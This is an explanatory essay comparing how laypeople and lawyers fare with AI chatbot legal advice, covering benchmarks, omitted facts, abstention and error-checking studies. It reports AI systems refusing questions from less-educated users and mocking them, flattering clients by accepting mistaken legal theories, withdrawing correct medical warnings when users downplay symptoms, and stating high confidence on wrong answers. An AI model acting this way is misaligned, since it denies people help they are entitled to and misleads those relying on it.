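Neither model could search the web, and both ran with little or no reasoning, so the results don't measure how often a chatbot with search makes these mistakes. The mistakes are hard to catch because someone who searches for "405%" may find it on an official page, and will see the problem only if they think to look for New Mexico's own limit.

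An answer is easier to check if it names the place it applies to. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, asked GPT-5.5 Pro whether shouting "I resign" at a manager and walking out counts as resigning. The reply began "Assuming you're in California", which would alert a user in Texas that it may not apply to them. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give an invented example of an answer that is harder to check. It tells a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating that there are "generally" 30 days to file a claim. The answer names no state, law or court, so the tenant has no obvious place to check it.

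### Picking an answer and writing one

Multiple-choice exams make AI systems look more reliable than they are when answering open questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, picked the right option on 90.5% of the 305 multiple-choice questions. The other 737 questions required written answers, which were scored out of 1 for agreement with an expert's answer. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 0.451, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.447.

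A score of 0.451 doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were right, because the scoring gave partial credit. Legal experts who graded a sample from all 15 models thought that 41.8% of the answers would be useful to a practising lawyer. Still, the gap is plausible, because multiple-choice questions list the possibilities to consider, whereas a tenant who asks what to do about a summons needs the chatbot to identify them.

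Older models showed a similar gap in Poland. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model on the exam used to select members of the country's public procurement appeal body. All three did reasonably well on the multiple-choice part but failed the written judgment.

The Colombian answers also show that checking whether a cited provision exists can catch few of the errors. The sample that Manrique and colleagues examined contained 5,140 citations of legal provisions. Of these, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to a provision that didn't exist. Looking up whether each provision existed would therefore have exposed about 3% of the bad citations. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for the weakest model.

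Two shortcuts that a layperson might try did not help much. The first is to trust an answer because it seems to address the question, but how well an answer addressed the question was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. The second is to ask another chatbot. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro got right alone.

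### Models that can search

Search tools help a great deal. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions about US law. The models could search the web and a database of court decisions. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed the points a correct answer had to make, an average of about nine per question. An answer passed only if it made every point and its sources checked out.

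Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing on 42.9% of the questions, compared with 8.7% without tools. GPT-5.4-mini did worst, with 12.6%. The marking was strict, and with partial credit Opus 4.8 earned 85% of the marks. But across all 13 models, the answers missed a central point on 29.5% of questions. Only 4.3% made every required point but failed because of a bad source.

Newer models do better. On 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), with 55.8%, followed closely by several others, including Claude Fable 5.1 with 55.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4%. The leaderboard appears to use about half the original questions, but Opus 4.8 scored nearly the same on both versions, so most of the improvement is probably real.

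Good research doesn't have to be expensive. Gemini 4 Carbon took about 52 minutes and $8.74 per question, but Muse Spark 1.3 Max did almost as well in five minutes for 59 cents. A person who gets an instant reply from a chatbot that hasn't searched may be relying on performance closer to Opus 4.8's 8.7%.

Family law had the lowest pass rate of the eight areas tested, averaging 15.9% across the 91 models on the leaderboard. The best model passed only 45.5% of the family law questions, though there were just 22 of them. Often neither side in a family law case has a lawyer.

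Other tests of 2026 models produced even worse results, but on harder or less relevant tasks. When Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, launched a test of complete law-firm documents, the top model, Claude Fable 5, fully passed 14.2% of tasks. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found at least one error in about 90% of attempts by agents running GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its questions concerned Chinese law, and the multiple-choice part included only questions that six other models had got wrong every time.

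A lawyer might not have done better than the AI systems with low pass rates. *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. 'The Big Players Didn't Play'* reports that AI tools, including ChatGPT, outscored a group of lawyers in a 2025 Vals study of legal research. Manrique and colleagues also describe a blind study in which sixteen American law professors preferred AI models' short answers to those of their peers. However, lawyers wrote the questions in *Legal Research Bench* and included the facts that mattered, which a layperson may not know to do.

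### What the answer leaves out

A lawyer interviewing a client asks about facts the client didn't think to mention. Escher and colleagues built test conversations from 65 court cases about people who had taken legal help from nonlawyers, and ran them on 23 chatbots, the newest from 2026. Four lawyers read ten conversations each. Fake cases concerned them less than the chatbots' failure to ask for essential facts, which was their main concern. In immigration matters, this failure led to muddled advice that included steps likely to bring migrants to the attention of officials seeking to deport them. Forty conversations are too few to show how often this happens.

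Errors in deadlines can be almost as hard to see. *Time as Structure* (2026) describes how four models calculated time limits in tribunal cases. The most advanced model did most of the arithmetic correctly but sometimes gave a deadline that contradicted its own working. A smaller model reached the right date through two mistakes that cancelled out. In one case, all four models differed from the tribunal by 206 days because they differed on when a continuing course of conduct counted, which checking the arithmetic would not have revealed.

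If a tenant doesn't mention a broken heater and the chatbot doesn't ask about the condition of the home, the chatbot's draft won't raise the heater as a defence. An automated citation checker would miss this omission, because it only checks whether the cases cited are real and the quotations and page numbers are correct.

A large fall in the error rate may therefore help the tenant only a little. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, ten cite a fake case and another ten omit a defence. The tenant catches eight of the fake cases and none of the omissions. If a new model stopped inventing cases but still missed the same defences, its error rate would halve, from 20% to 10%, but the number of errors the tenant misses would fall only from twelve to ten. The share of errors the tenant catches would drop from 40% to zero, even though the tenant was just as good at checking as before.

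## Why people without legal training get worse answers

The invented tenant got wrong answers twice as often as the lawyer, although both could have been using the same chatbot. The main reason to expect such a difference in practice is that they would ask different questions. A lawyer knows which facts decide a case and includes them, while a tenant may leave one out, bury it in a long story or start from a mistaken idea of the law.

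### One eviction in two people's words

Suppose a tenant in California types this:

> hi my landlord is evicting me, i got behind when i was off sick in january. hes had it in for me since i got the dog. he cant kick out a kid in winter right?? i told him about the heat loads of times. there was a paper on the door and then a man gave me another one on friday. how do i get him to give me more time

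A lawyer who had interviewed the tenant might type this instead:

> This is a residential tenancy in California. The heater failed on 2 December. The tenant told the landlord by text the next day, but the landlord has not repaired it. The tenant owes $3,600 in rent for January and February. On 10 February the landlord served a three-day notice demanding $3,900, including late fees. A process server handed the tenant a summons and complaint on Friday 20 February. When is the answer due, and which defences should it raise?

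A good model can work out from the lawyer's message that the answer is due by 6 March. It can also explain that the broken heater may be a defence and that the late fees may make the notice invalid. The tenant's message describes the same eviction but gives the model much less useful information.

| Fact | Lawyer's message | Tenant's message | What the tenant may not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | California | Missing | Which rules apply |
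| Second paper | Summons and complaint, 20 February | "another one on friday" | The 6 March deadline |
| Heater | Broken, reported, not repaired | "i told him about the heat" | A possible defence |
| Late fees | Part of the $3,900 | Missing | A possible flaw in the notice |
| Child in winter | Left out as irrelevant | Assumed to prevent eviction | That California has no such rule |

The tenant also asks the wrong question. A chatbot that answers it as asked might write a polite letter asking the landlord for more time. Even if the letter is excellent, the tenant could lose by default judgment while waiting for a reply. The tenant's belief about children and winter is plausible, since France suspends most evictions in winter, but a chatbot that accepts it will give false reassurance.

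### What laypeople leave out

Judges and court staff noticed these problems long before chatbots. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) describes a 2011 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. Chief judges and court clerks reported that papers from unrepresented litigants could be hard to read, leave out important information or bury the key facts in a long narrative.

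The survey recorded officials' impressions, and weak papers may partly reflect weak cases. An experiment by Toy-Cronin and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem by giving laypeople and lawyers the same facts to write claims from on a mock court website. According to Lou and Shin, the laypeople were less effective at reporting the legally relevant details. Retired judges, who weren't told who wrote each claim, rated the lay claims lower overall, though there were exceptions in both groups.

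*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a small Chinese study, measured the facts missing from questions put to a legal assistant. Eight law students and eight students of other subjects read about a real civil case for two minutes, then described it from memory as if they were the plaintiff and asked whether the court would support their claims. Each of the 50 cases depended on two disputed points, and legal experts had identified the key fact for each point.

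The law students included 86.6% of the key facts and the lay participants 68.1%, in messages of similar length. At least one key fact was missing from 44% of the lay messages and 21% of the law students' messages. Real litigants know their own cases far better than someone who has read about one for two minutes, so they may forget less. But they may also be upset or have less education than a university student, and a practising lawyer would probably do better than a law student.

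### Whether messy writing matters

Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, measure performance under the best conditions. Before a model is given a benchmark question, someone with legal training has put the facts in order, removed the irrelevant ones and made clear what stage the case has reached. An unrepresented litigant can't do this work, so a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a model will help people who have no lawyer.

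Lou and Shin took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law school exams, and made them messier. In one version they put a typo in every second, third or fourth word, producing phrases such as "Dd. Genius edtimates the vapue of a real state". In another they placed 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question and the same number after it. In a third they scattered the scenery sentences between those of the question.

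The three models tested, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, generally got fewer questions right when the text was messier, but adding more typing errors didn't always lower the score further. The models' ranking also changed, so the model that does best on clean questions may not be the best choice for a layperson.

This is weak evidence about current chatbots. The models were small and already old when Lou and Shin published the results in 2026. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so some of the drops could be due to chance. The misspellings and irrelevant details were also artificial. Few people misspell every second word, and a tenant is more likely to add irrelevant details about a dog than about a mountain view. Lou and Shin expect realistic clutter to do more damage, because a model could treat it as relevant.

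Newer models seem to handle everyday language well if it includes all the facts. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on how urgently patients needed care in 60 medical cases. The models chose an acceptable level of urgency 81.8% of the time when the cases were in exam format, and 78.7% when the same facts were in a patient's words and the models could answer freely. When they had to answer the patient's message with a single letter, they scored 84.4%, so the patient's wording probably didn't cause the drop.

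The patients' messages were still unusually complete. An AI model had written them under instructions to keep every fact, and half the cases included measurements such as laboratory results.

Murphy, a Harvard law student, found something similar in law in *Sure, I Can Draft a Complaint!* Murphy gave AI models short first-person accounts of housing, custody and injury disputes and had them draft complaints. GPT-5-mini's complaints all contained enough facts to support the claim, even though many cited cases that didn't exist or didn't help. But GPT-5-mini also did the grading, and Murphy had made sure the accounts contained every fact the claims needed. Both studies suggest that spelling and tone are now a minor problem, but neither shows what happens when a fact is missing.

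### Answering instead of asking

A model that lacks an important fact can explain how the answer depends on it, or it can abstain, which researchers use to mean declining to give a definite answer or asking for the missing fact first. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests whether models abstain when a question has no definite answer. According to Lou and Shin, Kirichenko and colleagues called abstention "an unsolved problem" and found that larger models were little better at it. Extra training to improve reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by an average of 24%.

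Those results are from 2025, but models from early 2026 had the same weakness. In *LexPilot*, Zhang and colleagues gave three models the students' messages that lacked key facts. The table shows how another AI model classified the responses.

| Response to a message with a key fact missing | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the user that the information was insufficient | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
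| Gave general advice covering different possibilities | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gave general advice that ignored the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicted the court's decision | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

In one example, a sheep belonging to a farmer's neighbour, Chen, ate the farmer's crops, and the farmer took one of Chen's sheep in revenge. The police mediated, and both sides signed a document. Chen later took 500 bundles of cornstalks from the farmer's field, and the farmer asked Kimi K2.5 about suing for their value. It replied that the demand was "completely justified" and that the farmer could sue. It didn't ask what the document said, although the farmer might have given up the cornstalks by signing it.

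General advice that covers several possibilities can be useful, but it leaves the reader to work out which one applies. A tenant who reads "if you have received a summons, you must respond within days" can look at the paper they received, but may choose the wrong possibility if they don't know what a summons is.

Chatbots also often give advice before asking questions. For *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four medical cases that opened with vague messages such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". They tried each case on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the first reply recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. Many of these replies also asked questions, but a patient who had already read reassuring advice might not answer them. The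 vomiting patient was a diabetic who had skipped an insulin injection, and none of the three first replies asked about long-term illness or medication.

### Why better models may help lawyers more

Lou and Shin warn that better legal reasoning could widen the gap between people with lawyers and people without them. A simple calculation shows how. Let *m* be the share of a group's questions that lack a key fact. If a model's error rate is *e*<sub>0</sub> on complete questions and *e*<sub>1</sub> on incomplete ones, the group's overall error rate is

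$$e = (1 - m)\,e_0 + m\,e_1$$

In the Chinese study, *m* was 0.44 for laypeople and 0.21 for law students, so the two groups' error rates would differ by 0.23(*e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>0</sub>). If a model gets 10% of complete questions wrong and 40% of incomplete ones, laypeople would get wrong answers 23.2% of the time and law students 16.3%, a difference of 6.9 percentage points.

Suppose a new model gets only 2% of complete questions wrong but is no better with incomplete ones. Error rates fall for both groups, to 18.7% and 10.0%, but the difference between them grows to 8.7 points. If the new model had instead halved the error rate on incomplete questions, to 20%, the difference would have shrunk to 2.3 points.

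The main *LexPilot* benchmark gives some support to this concern. Zhang and colleagues built 432 pairs of conversations from real Chinese judgments. One conversation in each pair included the key facts and the other omitted them. Ten models then predicted whether the court had granted each of the plaintiff's claims in full, in part or not at all. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the court, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Confusing a claim granted in full with one rejected entirely counts four times as much as an error of one step, such as confusing "in full" with "in part". The table gives the scores of five of the models.

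| Model | Key facts missing | After the model could ask questions | Key facts present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.553 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.381 | 0.369 | 0.518 |

Of the ten models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest when the key facts were present and lost the most when they were missing. Knowing what to tell a model therefore helps a user more when the model is stronger. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because even a model with excellent legal skills can't know what a document in the farmer's drawer says. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still did better than the other models on incomplete conversations, so someone who leaves out facts is better off with a stronger model.

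### Whether newer models ask the right questions

A model that asked for every missing fact would remove most of this disadvantage, and newer models can ask useful questions. In the *LexPilot* test, Zhang and colleagues told ten models to ask for important details when needed, and eight then made better predictions. Claude Opus 5 recovered about 40% of what it had lost through the missing facts, and GPT-5.6 Sol recovered about 26%.

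The rest of the loss remained partly because the models often didn't ask about the right things. In about a quarter of the conversations where the instructions required a question, Claude Opus 5 failed to ask a useful one in two attempts. Irrelevant questions could be worse than none. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.431 when it asked nothing, 0.557 after conversations that brought out the missing facts, and 0.386 after conversations that didn't.

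AI models have improved more slowly at questioning clients than at legal analysis. In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had 26 models interview simulated clients about 461 American and Chinese cases and write a legal memo on each. The models could ask up to ten times, and legal experts had listed the questions a good interviewer would ask. Scores on those questions barely changed across GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (56.3%, 53.7% and 57.6%), while the score for dealing with the legal issues rose from 46.7% to 54.1%. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score for legal reasoning, but stronger models have come out since.

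*DLawBench* also included four types of client. Models did best with cooperative clients, almost as well with clients who challenged them, and worse with clients who deferred to them or were reluctant to talk. So a tenant who assumes the chatbot will raise anything important may get a worse answer than one who argues with it.

Instructions can make a model ask questions earlier without ensuring that it asks the right ones. When Hua and colleagues told their three models to ask a few important questions before giving advice, none of the 12 first replies recommended home care. But only one model asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication in its first reply. Hua and colleagues had told the models to ask about danger signs, but a model still had to identify diabetes as a possible concern.

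Users don't necessarily mind the delay. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, compared an ordinary assistant with one that sought more context. Participants with their own health questions rated the second assistant more helpful and relevant, without knowing which was which. The ratings don't measure whether its advice was more accurate.

### Agreeing with a mistaken client

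Some questions include all the facts but rest on a wrong idea of the law. A model may accept that idea through sycophancy, its tendency to agree with what the user believes or wants. In *DLawBench*, Zhang and colleagues wrote two versions of each case, one as the client understood it and one as the court saw it. The simulated client knew only the first version, so a model had to question the client's account to get close to the court's version.

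One client believed that an employer had underpaid wages by withholding a performance bonus. Claude Opus 4.6 asked many relevant questions, gathered 95% of the facts and wrote a memo supported entirely by the interview. But it accepted the client's theory without first checking whether a contract or company policy promised the bonus. It scored zero on the legal issues the experts had listed.

A client like this would find the memo hard to fault, because checking its facts would only confirm what they had already told the model. A lawyer who typed in the same facts would be more likely to ask whether the client had any right to the bonus.

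Models can also abandon a correct answer when a user plays down the problem. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests in which simulated patients talked to medical chatbots running on models that included ChatGPT and Claude. The chatbots correctly recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, but some withdrew their warnings when the patient added a remark with no new medical information, such as "literally just a tiny amount". A legal chatbot might do the same when a tenant calls a summons "just another letter from his lawyer", though the medical tests can't show how often that would happen.

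### When the model knows who is asking

Models have also given different answers to the same question depending on who seemed to be asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3 on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Short biographies placed before the questions varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

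All three models answered significantly fewer of the questions about misconceptions correctly when the biography described someone with less education or a non-native speaker of English. The drops were smaller on the science questions, and GPT-4's drop for less educated users could have been due to chance. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

Claude also refused to answer these doubly disadvantaged users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase. When Claude refused less educated users, its language was condescending or mocking in 43.74% of cases. It told one user that a question seemed outside "your life experiences in your small village", although it answered the same question for others.

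These figures are out of date, because all three models are now several generations old. The biographies were also crude, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could build up a similar picture of a user. Every user in the experiment asked exactly the same question, so missing facts can't explain the difference in answers. A user who got a worse answer because of their biography couldn't have avoided it by writing a better question.

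### What happened when real people asked

The closest large trial with real lay users concerned medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, reports a trial of 1,298 adults recruited in the UK in 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They then chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought might be responsible. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

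When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

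Some participants never gave the model all the information it needed. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of its answers when prompted directly, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. Some participants narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

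Small differences in wording could also matter. Two participants sent the model very similar messages describing the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

The trial doesn't compare laypeople with experts, so it can't show how much better a doctor would have done with the same chatbot. Newer models might do better, but nobody appears to have repeated the trial with them or run a similar one in law. The closest legal studies used AI models to play the clients, which may make their results too optimistic. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with AI models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people. The simulated patients' results on that task also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find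 hard.

Users also missed information that the models gave them. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of the conversations with GPT-4o, but only about a third of participants' final answers included one. The three models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so their selections were barely better than chance. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

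## Whether laypeople and lawyers notice the errors

A tenant can avoid acting on a chatbot's mistakes by recognising which answers are wrong, or by distrusting the chatbot enough to ignore all its answers. A tenant who ignores them all also gets no benefit from the correct ones. Measuring how much people trust AI therefore doesn't show how well they catch its errors.

### Recognising errors and distrusting everything

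Psychologists call the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart "discrimination", and a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting "response bias". The earlier formula for the value of an answer assumed that users never discard a right one. If they mistakenly discard a share *f* of the right answers, the value becomes

$$V = (1 - e)(1 - f)\,b - e(1 - d)L$$

The table applies this to the invented tenant, who gets wrong answers 20% of the time, gains 3 by acting on a right answer and loses 10 by acting on a wrong one.

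| What the tenant does | Wrong answers rejected, *d* | Right answers rejected, *f* | Value per answer, *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Rejects half at random | 50% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Partly tells right from wrong | 50% | 10% | 1.16 |

A tenant who rejects half the answers at random catches as many errors as one who can partly tell right from wrong, but gets only about a sixth of the benefit. Distrusting answers in general helps only if they do more harm than good on average, which for this tenant happens above an error rate of about 23%. At 30%, a tenant who accepted every answer would lose 0.9 per answer and would do better to stop asking.

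Researchers often measure discrimination by the "area under the curve", or AUC. Here, it is the chance that a person rates a right answer higher than a wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

Even someone who is fairly good at spotting wrong answers must reject many right ones to avoid them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well AI models' own confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, and gives a typical AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the right answers. A tenant with the same ability would have to ignore about half of the good advice to reduce errors that much.

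### Acting on advice from ChatGPT or from a lawyer

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments on legal advice with 288 people living in the UK. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real Reddit posts. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered every question, and so did a lawyer who specialised in the subject and hadn't seen ChatGPT's answer. Each participant read all 18 questions, half with ChatGPT's answer and half with the lawyer's.

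In the first experiment, 100 people rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half of them didn't know who had written it, and they gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. The other half saw a label naming the source, and their averages were 7.42 and 7.30, a difference that could be chance. The second experiment repeated the unlabelled version with 78 new people, who again rated ChatGPT's advice higher, by 7.08 to 6.82. In the third, 110 people guessed whether ChatGPT or a lawyer had written each answer. Their average AUC was 0.59, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

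None of this shows that the participants missed errors. Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether any of the advice was right, so people may have preferred ChatGPT's answers because they were better. Being able to recognise ChatGPT's prose also doesn't mean someone can recognise bad advice.

One of the questions shows how hard it would have been to judge the advice itself. In it, a father's ticket supposedly cited "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name and said the section makes it an offence to obstruct the road unnecessarily. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offence to break the traffic order for a particular road. Both answers sound legally plausible, and both recommend gathering evidence and seeing a solicitor. A reader would have to look up the Act to discover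 that the two describe different offences.

Style may explain part of the preference. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words to their 170, but scored as harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also point out that lawyers tend to hedge, while ChatGPT often sounds confident. Participants were fairly willing to act on advice from either source, though they had no real legal problem at stake in the experiment.

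### Judging whether an answer is right

Nobody appears to have tested how many wrong legal answers laypeople reject when right and wrong ones are mixed together. The closest experiments are in other fields. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people did barely better than chance at choosing among a chatbot's right and wrong suggestions.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the judgement more directly. They showed 301 Americans questions from academic exams and trivia quizzes, each with an AI model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models had answered between 50% and 63% of the chosen questions correctly. Participants overestimated the accuracy of the models' ordinary answers. The models' internal confidence scores, which participants couldn't see, distinguished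 right answers from wrong ones better than participants did. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

The models in that experiment were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long out of date. People may still misjudge the answers of newer models, because most participants didn't know the subjects and had only the explanation to judge by. A tenant reading about defences to eviction is in much the same position.

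In law too, how relevant an answer seems is a poor guide to its accuracy, as Manrique and colleagues found with Colombian law. Asking the chatbot how sure it is may not help either. In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave three consumer chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and had each rate its confidence out of 10 (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). Meta AI, used through WhatsApp, got 19 problems wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or higher on all of them. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got seven wrong and gave four of those a 9 or higher. Perplexity got 14 wrong and gave nine of those a 9 or higher. In one case, it invented a seven-day period for putting things right where the law requires at least 30 days' notice. The instructions may have inflated these ratings, because they told the chatbots to answer like a Supreme Court judge and give a definite verdict.

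People also misjudge their own work when they use AI. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the admission test for American law schools. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that they got about 13 right on average but believed they had got about 17. Even someone who guessed their score correctly might not have known which answers were wrong.

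Participants who scored higher on a test of AI literacy were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. This is a correlation, and understanding how a language model works is different from having the habit of looking up every case it cites. Still, the result gives some reason not to assume that a general lesson about AI would make tenants better at catching its errors.

Overconfidence can also lead people to reject good advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overrated their competence tended to dismiss AI recommendations they should have accepted. A tenant who is certain that no court evicts a child in winter might ignore a chatbot's correct answer to the contrary.

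Being misled by AI may prompt people to check its work more than general knowledge does. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students, 79% of whom had come across a fake case cited by an AI system. Students who had come across several rated how often they checked AI citations by hand at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. But the checking may have come first, since a student who never checks is unlikely to find a fake. The students were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey can't show how many errors they would have caught.

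Even among these future lawyers, about 53% said they checked AI answers only sometimes, although 82% knew that filing an invented case could put them in contempt of court.

### Lawyers who could have checked

Court records show that practising lawyers also file errors they could have caught. The main collection is a database that the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin began in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from AI, usually a fabricated citation. It also includes some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from about 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*).

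Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted 1,492 American entries. Unrepresented litigants accounted for 885 of them, or 59%, and lawyers for 587, or 39%. Most of the rest involved experts, judges or prosecutors.

Liu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the unrepresented share had been rising every year, but any recent rise has been small. The share was already about 58% in Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, which uses American data downloaded in October 2025. Figures for April 2026 in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) work out to 60%, though they may cover other countries too.

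Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, excluded unrepresented litigants and read the court orders in 114 cases involving lawyers. She identified 129 law firms and public offices. Half were lawyers working alone, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, one of them in four cases within 30 days.

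The typical lawyer in these cases therefore has little support, and Pfefferkorn describes such lawyers dealing with heavy caseloads, illness and family duties. But small practices make up most of the American legal profession, so the 90% figure alone doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless than others. Lou and Shin note that prominent firms were still filing false AI-generated material in April 2026.

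Many of these lawyers missed fabricated sources, which are the easiest errors to catch. Of the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's database in early April 2026, 46 were American, and 40 of those involved at least one fabricated source, usually a court decision. A free search would have exposed most of these fabrications.

Specialist legal tools didn't prevent the errors. Vaquill found that court records named the AI tool in only 117 of the lawyers' entries. About half of those mentioned ChatGPT, but 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the company that makes Westlaw. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that six months later, another federal court reviewed filings by someone who had taken legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

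Lawyers and laypeople have partly different reasons for not checking AI output. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers told the court they hadn't had time. With unrepresented litigants, judges more often point out that they lacked access to legal databases and didn't know that AI can invent cases. Pfefferkorn found, though, that many of the lawyers hadn't known this either.

The share of errors a user catches depends on how often they check and how much each check reveals. Suppose a lawyer catches 95% of fabricated citations when looking them up, but does so in only one draft out of three. The lawyer catches about 32% overall. A layperson who catches only 60% but checks every draft does almost twice as well on fabricated citations, though not on real cases that don't support the argument.

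The records can't show what share of errors lawyers catch, because they don't include the fake cases that lawyers find and delete. The 587 entries are consistent with lawyers catching nearly all errors or very few.

### Sixty per cent of the incidents, and an unknown share of the filings

Unrepresented litigants account for about 60% of the American incidents if only they and lawyers count. Whether that is a lot depends on how many filings they make. If *s* is their share of incidents and *q* their share of filings, the odds that one of their filings leads to an incident, relative to the odds for a represented party, are approximately

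$$\frac{s/(1 - s)}{q/(1 - q)}$$

The approximation works because incidents are rare. The table keeps *s* at 60% and changes only *q*.

| Assumed share of filings, *q* | Where the figure comes from | Relative odds of an incident |
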